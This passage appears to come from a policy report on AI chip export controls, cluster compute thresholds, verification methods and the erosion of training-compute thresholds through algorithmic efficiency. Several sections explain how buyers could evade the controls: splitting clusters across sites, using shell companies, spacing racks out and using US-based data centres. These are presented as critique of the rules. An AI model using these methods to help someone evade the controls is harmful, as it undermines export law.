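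McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* is the fullest critique of the January rule, which it calls "strategically incoherent". (McGuire writes "or" between the two technical limits, but a chip has to be under both.) Exporters must certify that sales to China won't delay any American order or divert factory capacity. With HBM in short supply worldwide, exporters could rarely certify this honestly, so strict enforcement would block nearly all sales. McGuire estimates that loose enforcement would let through about a million H200s, since Nvidia had sold about two million in the United States. China would then install 250 percent more AI computing power in 2026 than its own chips would provide.

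Exporters have to certify that buyers will keep the Chinese military from using the exports, but the most likely buyers include Tencent, which the US Defense Department lists as a Chinese military company. McGuire says the Commerce Department could almost never prove that a certification was knowingly false. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) also finds the conditions hard to audit after export, and CNAS calls the safeguards "almost entirely unenforceable".

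These criticisms seem right about supply and end use. They apply much less to the conditions that prevent redesign, because a laboratory can measure a chip and auditors can check American sales against invoices. But the rule also removes the incentive to redesign by allowing the full product. An H200 has almost seven times the H20's TPP and 20 percent more memory bandwidth, so the limits resist redesign but allow a much more capable chip. McGuire also worries that officials will apply the same formula to newer chips. Allowing China half the American sales volume of the GB300, Nvidia's Blackwell flagship, could give it 2.5 million chips in 2027.

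### Shipments since January 2026

Officials approved many chips, but few reached mainland China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) says applicants requested 3.4 million chips and officials approved more than 879,000. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) says the approvals came between December 2025 and May 2026, so some may predate the rule. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. The total is close to the cap of almost 900,000 H200-equivalents that CNAS calculated in January. The committee also says some of Nvidia's applications relied on "possible chip-smuggling fronts", which, if true, supports McGuire's doubts about the certifications.

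The Chinese government held up most of the deliveries. It reportedly told companies in January that it would approve H200 imports only in special cases, such as university research. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) still described deliveries as negligible. The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), but most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

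According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and around 600,000 more were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. Those 600,000 chips would be worth $12 billion at even $20,000 each, which is hard to reconcile with $2.4 billion in sales unless Nvidia had not yet booked most of them.

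Chinese import policy has thus limited shipments more than the American cap has, and the sale condition has hardly been tested. The stock in Hong Kong is still large. If a single cluster could run 600,000 H200s at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, it would pass the EU's training threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 12 hours.

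## Counting and verifying whole clusters

A limit on each chip does not restrict how many chips a buyer can connect. A rule can instead count the total computing power of a cluster. This is harder to redesign around, because splitting a fast chip into four slow ones leaves the total unchanged. But officials then have to decide which machines belong to the same cluster and who owns them, and datasheets do not provide that information.

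### The 2022 supercomputer definition

The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced a cluster metric in October 2022, alongside its first chip limits. A company needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a "supercomputer" in China, even if the chips are too slow to require one on their own. The definition covers any system with a peak speed of at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. (A petaflop here is a thousand trillion operations per second.) The volume limit determines which machines count as one system. It is the space occupied by 400 equipment racks, each 6.5 feet high, that together cover 6,400 square feet of floor.

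In April 2025 the Institute for Progress argued that a facility where Tencent had trained a large model on H20s very likely breached this control, and that DeepSeek's cluster of H800s probably did too. Whether they did depends on what counts as 32-bit arithmetic, because Nvidia's tensor cores have a mode called TF32 that takes in 32-bit numbers but rounds them to 19 bits before multiplying.

| Cluster | Ordinary 32-bit speed (petaflops) | TF32 speed (petaflops) |
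|---|---|---|
| 5,000 H20s | 220 | 370 |
| 2,048 H800s | 137 | 1,013 |

A cluster of 5,000 H20s, enough for Tencent's run by the earlier estimate, exceeds the limit on either reading. DeepSeek's cluster exceeds it only if TF32 counts. Neither comes near 100 petaflops at 64 bits. Even a clear breach would not settle who was at fault, because a supplier must get a licence only if it knew, or had good reason to believe, where the chips were going.

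The volume is easy to design around. With one eight-chip server in each rack, 41,600 cubic feet holds 3,200 H20s, or 141 petaflops of ordinary 32-bit speed. An operator could fill many halls at that spacing and connect them all with optical cables without having 200 petaflops in any 41,600 cubic feet. The operator would need more floor space and longer cables.

### The rule of November 2026

The supercomputer control did not cover a Chinese company that rented computers abroad. The bureau advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company that could not buy H100s could therefore rent thousands of them in Malaysia.

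The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that controlled chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. BIS reviews applications case by case, so exceeding the threshold does not automatically bar the supply. The computing power can come from one data centre or from several "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

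The table converts the threshold into chips.

| Chip | Number with 12 million TPP | Combined memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2,400 | 4,800 |
| H100 | 760 | 2,500 |
| H20 | 5,070 | 20,300 |
| B300 | 200 | 1,600 |

At 16 bits, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. A developer that achieves 40 percent of this for 90 days performs

0.4 × 7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

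That is a little under a quarter of the EU's threshold for training runs. The figure for 200 B300s is only about 1.6 × 10²⁴, because that chip gets its TPP from an unusually fast 4-bit mode. DeepSeek trained V3 on hardware with 32 million TPP, so its data-centre provider would have needed a licence.

Renting 760 H100s for 90 days, or 1.6 million chip-hours, would cost only about $3.3 million at the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed in its own accounts. The threshold also leaves a lot of room for running models, as opposed to training them. By the earlier estimate for long texts, the same 760 chips, in 95 servers of eight, could keep up about 16,000 conversations at once with a 70-billion-parameter model, at up to 42 tokens a second each. Someone could use that capacity to run a large automated search for software flaws without a licence.

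The H20 row is for scale. The licence requirement covers chips in the controlled classifications, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fall outside them. A landlord in a third country could apparently fill a hall with H20s for a Chinese tenant without needing a licence under this rule, so the cluster rule has the same gaps as the chip rule.

A limit on operations per second also suits rented computers poorly, because it ignores how long each tenant uses them. A company that rents 10,000 H100s for one week reaches 13 times the threshold and performs about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, while one that rents 750 for a year stays below the threshold and performs four times as many. Chip-hours would track training better, and cloud companies already record them for billing.

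### Whose computing power it is

The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in guidance on an earlier licensing scheme that different parties may own a data centre, guard it, own the chips inside, run the digital security and use the computing power. A rule that attributes chips to a company therefore has to specify which of these parties counts. Since November 2023, a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the chips are delivered. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports that officials restated this in May 2026. The 2023 rule attributes a chip to the company that receives it. The November 2026 rule keeps the ultimate-parent test but applies it to the company that uses the chip, even if it does so through an intermediary.

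A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company therefore counts as Chinese, but a Beijing office of an American company does not. This is a cautious presumption, like the type rule in SALT II, and the drafters based it on something a supplier can look up. It does little to establish control in harder cases, such as a start-up whose Chinese founders have moved its headquarters to Singapore, or a reseller that will not name its customers. BIS expects data centres and exporters to investigate direct and indirect ownership. Its January 2026 rule on H200s had already made licences depend on checking customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

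The rule also applies to chips after their sale. If a data centre first serves local banks and later gives a Chinese company more than 12 million TPP, the owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer then needs a licence. Morrison Foerster explains that this applies even to a holder that had no part in the original export. Data centres that already had such customers before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Their chips are already installed in other countries, so the US government's main hold over the owners is its control over future shipments.

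BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what people see in online shops and on social media, because it reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security. But a company can use the same H100s to rank videos in the day and train a language model at night, and some of the largest Chinese renters do both kinds of work. The company would need a licence to switch, but that requirement only helps if someone notices the change. The exemption for Soviet space-tracking radars caused a similar dispute at Krasnoyarsk, although the radar, unlike a change of workload, was visible from orbit.

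### Splitting a cluster

A tenant that wants more than 12 million TPP can try to split the total among sites, customers or companies set up for the purpose.

Dividing a training run among sites reduces training quality only slightly if the developer uses DiLoCo, a method in which groups of chips exchange data infrequently. For a 70-billion-parameter model, each site sends 140 gigabytes per exchange. If a training step takes ten seconds and the sites exchange data every hundred steps, each site has to send about 1.1 gigabits per second on average, which a good business internet line can carry. Four sites just under the threshold would together perform 9.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days.

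Four sites used to train one model probably count as linked. But if four unrelated cloud companies own the sites and only the customer's software connects them, each company sees one customer below the limit and some encrypted traffic that resembles a backup. None of the companies has the knowledge that triggers the licence requirement.

How the rule adds up separate customers' computing power also matters, and BIS's introduction refers to computing power both for "companies" and for "an entity". If ten Chinese tenants each rent 500 H100s in one building, each tenant is below the threshold, but the building as a whole has more than six times the threshold. Adding the tenants together would stop a company from avoiding the threshold by splitting itself into ten tenants, but it would also make a small firm's access depend on who else rents space there. Morrison Foerster tells clients that the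 threshold and the aggregation method are key subjects for public comments, which are open until 19 January 2027.

Shell companies are the cheapest way to evade the rule. Registering one costs far less than designing a chip, and a nominee owner can hide the ultimate parent from a data-centre landlord who cannot demand bank records. A sounder metric would be the total chip-hours that all providers supply to one ultimate parent. Cloud companies would have to report their customers to a government or to one another through a shared register, which they would resist. Without a register, the rule measures supply at each data centre, although the danger depends on the total that one customer can assemble.

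### First reactions

Suppliers have gone well beyond the rule. They have told "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, that they will not deliver if any of the capacity will go to Chinese firms, according to a CNBC report summarised in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia earlier let customers rent up to half of their chips to Chinese firms. Under that limit, a neocloud with 100,000 GPUs can rent out 50,000, so it constrains small companies more than large ones. A limit of zero is the easiest to apply, because nobody has to add up chips, but it shuts out the small Chinese customers whom the government chose to leave alone. Thousands of B300s have gone up for sale since the rule took effect, and their rental price has fallen by about 7 percent in a month.

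Morrison Foerster says the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also makes "contestable assertions" about whether data centres that served Chinese companies before the rule were legal. Others object to how the government produced the rule. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen. China has threatened countermeasures.

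The largest gap may be within the United States. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags* that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre there and use it from abroad. The rule applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it does not cover a sale within the United States.

### H100-equivalents in draft treaties

An international agreement could not rely on "companies headquartered in China", since China would be a party. The drafts therefore count hardware, whoever uses it, and several people have proposed the H100 as the unit:

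H100-equivalents = total TPP of the chips ÷ 15,832

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, wrote a draft treaty in November 2025 that would require any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared and monitored facility. That limit equals two standard servers, or about 250,000 TPP, and is 47 times lower than the American threshold. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the same institute suggested half that limit, eight top chips from 2024, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

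The number 16 makes sense given the draft's limits on training. A hidden cluster of that size, running at 40 percent of peak, would need 18 days to perform 10²² operations, the point at which the draft requires monitoring, and five years to perform 10²⁴, which the draft prohibits. A drafter can check that kind of calculation and redo it when chips or algorithms change, but the American threshold came with no such explanation.

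The draft also has a better definition of a cluster. Chips form one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between servers exceed 25 gigabits per second, or if their owner has networked them to work on one task. The last condition would cover the DiLoCo run described above, even though that run would need only about a twentieth of that bandwidth. However, inspectors would have to infer that chips share a task, whereas they can measure the bandwidth of a link.

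Measuring a cluster in H100-equivalents hides many differences between chips. By TPP, a B300 counts as 3.8 H100s, but at 16 or 8 bits it is only about 2.5 times as fast. Sixteen H100-equivalents can be four B300s, 48 RTX 4090 gaming cards without fast links, or 107 H20s. The H20s would have eight times the memory bandwidth of 16 H100s and be much better at generating text for a few users at a time. The unit works reasonably well for comparing countries' total stocks, where such differences partly average out. For a small cluster, a drafter would do better to add a second limit on combined memory bandwidth, so that a cluster exceeding either limit would count.

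A limit of 16 is also much harder to verify than a limit of 760, because there are many more places to hide two servers than a hundred.

### What an outsider can check

Verification methods differ in what they prove and how much they reveal to inspectors. A state may refuse an inspection that would reveal too much, as the Soviet Union did in the 1970s.

| Method | What it can confirm | Readiness | What the inspector learns |
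|---|---|---|---|
| Site visits and chip counts | Type and number of chips at a declared site | Usable now, with permission | Layout, suppliers, network design |
| Sales and customs records | Rough flows between countries, first buyers | Usable now, with large gaps | Trade secrets, customer lists |
| Location checks by signal delay | That a chip is within some distance of a known point | Early products | Approximate position of each chip |
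| Power and satellite data | Existence and rough size of large sites | Usable now for large sites | Little beyond what is visible outside |
| Reporting built into chips | Identity, use and links of each chip | Research and prototypes | Potentially everything, if badly designed |
| Repeating parts of a declared job | That the declared computation took place | Small demonstrations | Model and data, unless a neutral machine does the work |

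Site visits are the simplest way to check a cluster. If an operator declares 12,500 servers but has secretly removed 5 percent of them, an inspector who looks for 60 serial numbers chosen at random has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). Counting switches and cables also gives a fair idea of which racks can work together. Visits to declared sites can't show that there are no undeclared ones, which was the old weakness of nuclear inspections.

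Sales records can point to missing chips. Nanos and colleagues compare customs statistics and find that China records 75 times more imports of Taiwanese servers, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. Much of this gap is innocent, because China reports where goods were made and Taiwan reports where it first sent them. The same customs category also includes ordinary servers. Prices are stronger evidence, because servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, the price of an AI server. Nanos and colleagues estimate the trade visible in public statistics at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that would be about 220,000 chips, or 290 times the number of H100s at the new threshold. They call such statistics "infallible", which is too strong, since an average price cannot identify a chip, a buyer or a breach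 of the rules. Their larger estimate, that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, rests partly on private data.

Location checks have a firmer basis, in physics. A trusted server sends a chip a question, and the chip signs the answer with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so

distance ≤ ½ × 200,000 km/s × time for the round trip

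If a server in Singapore gets a correct answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away, so it cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. An owner can make a chip look further away than it is by delaying the answer, but cannot make it look nearer, so a slow answer does not establish where the chip is. The method fails if someone extracts the key from the chip, and it does not show who is using the chip. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install, though the customers who install it will mostly be honest ones.

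Satellite images and electricity records can reveal only large clusters. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 100,000 of them draw 140 megawatts and need substations and rows of cooling equipment. The 760 H100s that reach the American threshold draw about 1.1 megawatts, no more than a large office building can use. The 16 in the draft treaty draw 22 kilowatts, less than one fast charger for electric cars. Electricity use is also an imprecise measure of computing capacity. One megawatt can run A100s with a combined TPP of about 6 million or B300s with about 30 million, so an inspector needs to know which chips are inside.

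Reporting built into chips could provide more information. A secure part of the processor could record how many operations the chip performs and which other chips it exchanges data with, then sign a summary without disclosing the model. Experts disagree sharply on when this could be ready. Gaining buyers' trust may be harder than the engineering. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20, which Nvidia denied having built. Buyers who already suspect a chip will not readily accept a component that reports on them. The several million chips already installed also have no such component.

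An inspector can check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals, along with a record of the data used in between. The inspector picks intervals at random, repeats the training from the saved copy at the start of each, and compares the result with the next saved copy, allowing for small rounding differences. If 5 percent of the intervals are false, repeating 60 of them has a 95 percent chance of exposing at least one, and in a run with 10,000 intervals this takes 0.6 percent of the original computation. The model and the data are among the developer's most valuable secrets, so the two sides would need to run the check on a machine that neither could secretly control.

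Rerunning a job proves that it happened but does not rule out another job running alongside it. If an operator's declared work accounts for only 25 percent of peak speed instead of the usual 40 or so percent, the missing 15 points could be due to poor software or a hidden run that takes more than a third of the cluster's real output. Power meters and link monitors would help distinguish the two. They might also help with the recommender exemption, since a traditional recommender spends much of its time looking up entries in huge tables, while training a language model keeps the arithmetic units busy. But newer recommenders use the same kind of network as language models, so this difference is shrinking.

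No method is sufficient alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) concluded that states could eventually combine six largely independent approaches: security features in the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three that rely on people, such as protection for whistle-blowers. It also found that many of the technologies had yet to be built or properly tested against attack. The human methods deserve more attention than they usually get, because a cluster needs electricians, network engineers and accountants, any of whom can report something that no meter would detect.

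From the easiest to check to the hardest, the main metrics rank roughly as follows:

1. The peak speed and memory bandwidth of a type of chip, which a laboratory can measure on a sample.
2. The number of chips at a declared site, and so their total TPP or H100-equivalents.
3. The location of a particular chip that its owner has agreed to make traceable.
4. Whether separate racks or sites work as one cluster. Cables help, but rare exchanges over the internet are easy to miss.
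5. The total operations in a training run, which require logs, repeated samples and an account of the remaining time.
6. The ultimate user of rented chips, because a false company can pass every technical check.
7. The purpose of the computation, which an owner can change in minutes.

A country's total stock of chips has no fixed place in this order. Production records can support an estimate to within some hundreds of thousands of chips, which is accurate enough to compare the United States with China but too imprecise to find the two servers that a strict treaty would prohibit.

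Under the November 2026 rule, an inspector in Malaysia could count 1,000 H100s in an afternoon and confirm that their combined TPP exceeds 12 million. To determine whether the owner needs a licence, the inspector would also have to know who the tenant's ultimate parent is and whether the chips were being used to recommend videos.

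## How algorithmic efficiency erodes a compute threshold

Limits on chips and clusters, and laws based on the number of operations in a training run, depend on a link between computation and capability. Each year, better algorithms increase the capability that a given amount of computation can produce.

### How well computation predicts capability

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into one capability scale. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on it and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They built the scale without using any data on computation, yet capability rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of training operations:

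capability = *k* × ln(operations) + *b*

Here *k* measures how much extra computation helps, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of *k*, 0.168, comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, chosen because Meta trained all the models in a family with the same recipe. Ten times more computation therefore adds about 0.39, a little over a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Covering the whole distance through computation alone would take about 500 times as much.

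A single score hides differences between models. Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding test than their general score predicted, and worse on a test that uses images. A model could also be better or worse than its general score predicts at something that worries governments, such as finding flaws in software.

The evidence on dangerous abilities is much thinner. Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that training computation is a poor guide to what an AI system can do as a weapon. The Ukrainian military uses models with only millions of parameters, on processors about a fourteenth as powerful as an H100. There is also a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to identify radars and missile parts on American and allied destroyers. No training threshold would catch either. But each of these systems does one narrow job, while current laws set thresholds for general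 models that might carry out a cyberattack without supervision or help a novice make a biological weapon. Those tasks require broad knowledge and planning, so the general scale is probably a fair guide to them, though that is a guess rather than a measurement.

### Training thresholds in law

| Law | Threshold (operations) | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Enforceable since August 2026 |
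| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 10²⁶ | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| President Biden's order of October 2023 | 10²⁶ | Revoked in January 2025 |

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the version of New York's law signed in December 2025 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computation. It also covered any model made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. An amendment signed on 27 March 2026, before the law took effect, removed the cost condition and the distillation clause. The remaining definition is nearly the same as California's. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that California counts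 the computation used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as in the original training run.

The European threshold dates from 2023. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold within months and that the European Commission had not committed to changing it.

### The erosion formula

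Suppose a capability takes *C*₀ operations to reach today, and the amount needed halves every *h* months. After *t* months it takes

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

If *h* is eight months, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations now will need about 4.4 × 10²⁴ in three years, less than a twentieth of the computation that triggers the Californian law.

The figure of eight months comes from a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI. They fitted a statistical model to data on language models from 2012 to 2023 and found a total efficiency gain of about 22,000 times. Later estimates range from somewhat slower to much faster. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports training experiments that account for a gain of 3,360 times over the same years. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach) puts the rate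 at 1.6 times a year if the data and model size stay the same. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 or 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025, depending on how the results are averaged. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of ten times a year.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation needed | *h* (months) | Needed after three years, starting from 10²⁶ |
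|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data and size | 1.6 times | 18 | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | 11 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 2024 Epoch study | 2.8 times | 8 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6 times | 4.6 | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 times | 3.6 | 1.0 × 10²³ |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | 3 | 2.4 × 10²² |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | 2 | 4.6 × 10²⁰ |

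The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 50,000 after three years. Each estimate also has a wide range. Epoch AI gives an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50 times a year, and MIRI expects 20 times for the coming year, with a range from 2 to 200.

### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. The 2024 study covers only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. MIRI includes later stages and measures "catch-up" progress, which is how quickly the computation needed to match an existing capability falls. It estimates this from the slope of a line drawn through the models that reached each capability level with the least computation so far. Catch-up progress is more relevant to a threshold meant to keep a known capability out of reach, because an imitator can use everything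 the leaders have published, including their models' answers.

The method is fragile, though, because each line passes through only a few models. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training computation. Taken literally, that implies training efficiency improves by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, a year.

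Statistical models rely less on coincidences but require more assumptions. In the formula of Ho and colleagues, any improvement that extra computation doesn't explain is credited to better algorithms, so the estimate depends heavily on *k*. Using the value of *k* from the Llama 2 family gives a gain of 4 times a year, while using the one from Llama 3.1 gives 20 times. The 2024 study also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI, whose writer worked on that study, accepts that this is false and reports a critic's argument that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

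Developers also tune models to do well on popular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is. A commenter on *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* thought that MIRI's results were too high for catch-up progress, but that 3 times a year was too low. That seems sensible. For a developer copying a known capability, eight months is more likely to be too long than too short.

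### Gains that appear only at large scale

The formula uses one *h* for every size of training run. Gundlach and colleagues found that this is probably wrong. They took a small modern language model, removed improvements such as better optimisers one at a time, and measured how much more computation it needed. Most improvements saved less than half the computation. Together they made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an older design, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times.

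The largest improvement was the change from LSTMs, which read text one piece at a time, to the Transformer, which almost all language models now use. This efficiency gain grew with scale, from about 8 times at a modest level of performance to 29 times at a better one, and the trend implies about 350 times at 1.3 × 10²² operations. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data added another factor of 3.7 at that scale. At 10¹⁶ operations, all the improvements together might give a gain of only about 20 times.

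A developer held to small training runs would therefore have gained much less from the past decade of research than the 22,000 figure suggests. Projecting the historical rate forward is also a problem. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains how one invention whose advantage grows with computation can look like a steady stream of new ones. A series of ever larger modern models seems to become 63 percent more efficient each year when measured against LSTMs, but its advantage over a standard Transformer is a constant factor of two. Since everybody already uses Transformers, switching to them can't further reduce the compute needed for today's capabilities.

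This is a good reason to doubt the highest estimates, but not to assume that erosion will stop. The experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ operations, so the results for large models are extrapolated across several orders of magnitude. The experiments also left out most of the effect of better data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of the recent gains. Models have kept improving over the past year without much growth in training computation, and better data explains that more easily than scale does.

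### Fewer chips for the same capability

A training run that needs fewer operations also needs fewer chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that would have required 10,000 H100s in 2022 but only about 1,000 two years later, with algorithmic efficiency improving roughly threefold each year.

To train a model with a capability that now takes 10²⁶ operations, a developer would need about 32,500 H100s running for 90 days at 40 percent of peak speed. Three years later, the developer would need about 1,440 if *h* is eight months, 150 if the compute required falls sixfold each year, or 32 if it falls tenfold. Thirty-two is only twice the 16 H100s that the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would leave unmonitored. The developer could do the same run within the American limit on remote access,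 equal to about 760 H100s, after about three and a half years at the slowest of these rates and 20 months at the fastest.

So a rule that limits hardware erodes at the same rate as a rule that limits training, even if no chip gets faster and nobody redesigns anything. The price of a given amount of chip speed also falls by a factor of about 1.3 a year. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost $140 million today. In three years, with *h* at eight months and hardware prices falling at that rate, it would cost about $3 million.

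Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that limits on computation would stop being practical if algorithms became efficient enough for a single consumer graphics card to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Well before that, governments would have to lower both the training threshold and the cluster size at which monitoring begins, and small clusters are the hardest to find.

### Leaders gain too

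Better algorithms help everyone who uses them, including the developers with the most chips. Pilz, Heim and Brown make this point in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, which distinguishes an "access effect", where more people can reach a given capability, from a "performance effect", where each developer gets a better model from the computation it already has. The developers with the most computation therefore tend to be the first to reach new capabilities, including dangerous ones.

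Suppose one country trains with 10²⁷ operations and export controls limit a rival to 10²⁵. If algorithms become ten times more efficient in both countries, the rival's run is equivalent to 10²⁶ operations with the old algorithms, and the leader's to 10²⁸. The ratio is still a hundred, which is a lead of 0.77 on Ho and colleagues' scale, or about three-quarters of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. If the best methods work better in larger runs, the lead grows.

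But the rival also reaches the leader's starting level after 6.6 halvings, which take about four and a half years if *h* is eight months, or two years if efficiency improves tenfold each year. A limit on computation can therefore preserve a lead indefinitely without keeping any particular capability out of reach.

A lead in AI helps a lot in a contest between armies but much less against a group that wants to make a biological weapon, because the weapon works even if someone else has a better model. Pilz, Heim and Brown reply that those in the lead can use the time before others catch up to find the danger, and governments can use it to prepare defences. That is true, but it makes the limit a way to delay the danger, and its value depends on what governments do during a delay of two or four years.

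### Distillation, fine-tuning and longer thinking

A developer can also gain capability that a count of its own training operations misses.

Distillation is the clearest case. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's ability with 3 percent of the teacher's training computation. The student's figure excludes the computation used to train the teacher. The original New York law covered distilled copies of covered models, but the amended law seems to cover them only if their own training exceeds 10²⁶ operations.

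Distillation is limited by the need for someone to first train the stronger "teacher" model. It is therefore a bigger problem for a law that attaches duties to large models than for a treaty that prohibits them. If a treaty bans training above a threshold and everyone complies, there is no stronger teacher to copy. The EU, Californian and New York laws let developers train models of any size, and anyone who can collect enough of a large model's answers may be able to copy part of what it learned.

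Fine-tuning starts from a finished model. Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a single improvement after pre-training usually brings the same gain as using 5 to 30 times the original computation (listed by Epoch AI). The Californian and New York definitions account for this by counting all the computation used over a model's history. But the New York bill defines a "frontier developer" as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations on the model (New York State Senate, 2026). A company that downloads someone else's model and fine-tunes it with a thousandth of that amount therefore appears to fall outside the law, even though the model is covered. Cooley advises such companies to check whether the law applies to them.

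A count of training operations also doesn't capture the ability that reasoning models gain by working longer on each question. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to these models improved performance on some tests about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training computation, though the models cost much more to run. By that estimate, a reasoning model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations could match a non-reasoning model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ on those tests.

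A regulator who ranked GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 by training computation would have wrongly placed GPT-4.5 higher. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation because it focused on the later stages of training a smaller model. Yet at its high reasoning setting, GPT-5 scored 0.56 higher than GPT-4.5 on the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, a gap that would otherwise take about 28 times more computation.

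Barnett suggests that if a model is dangerous only when it uses a great deal of computation for long reasoning, the danger may be confined to large clusters that inspectors already watch. But a small group could run a model that is dangerous without much extra reasoning, because a model that took 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on a few.

### Would a cap slow the research?

Researchers need computation to find better algorithms, so capping it might slow the erosion of a compute threshold. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this idea on 36 past innovations that went into Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he estimated the number of operations used in the experiments that introduced it and the speed of the hardware they ran on.

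About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible under a cap equal to the computation used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. A limit of eight H100s would also have allowed about half. Nine took almost no operations because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, although some needed many chips for a short test. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

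The study probably misjudges the effect of a cap in both directions. It counts only published successes, leaving out failed attempts and the larger tests that show whether a method still works at scale. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would waste less compute. The study also gives every innovation the same weight, which matters if a few of them produced most of the gains. The Transformer, which Gundlach and colleagues credit with most of the gain, points towards Barnett's conclusion, since the original experiments took only about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on eight chips.

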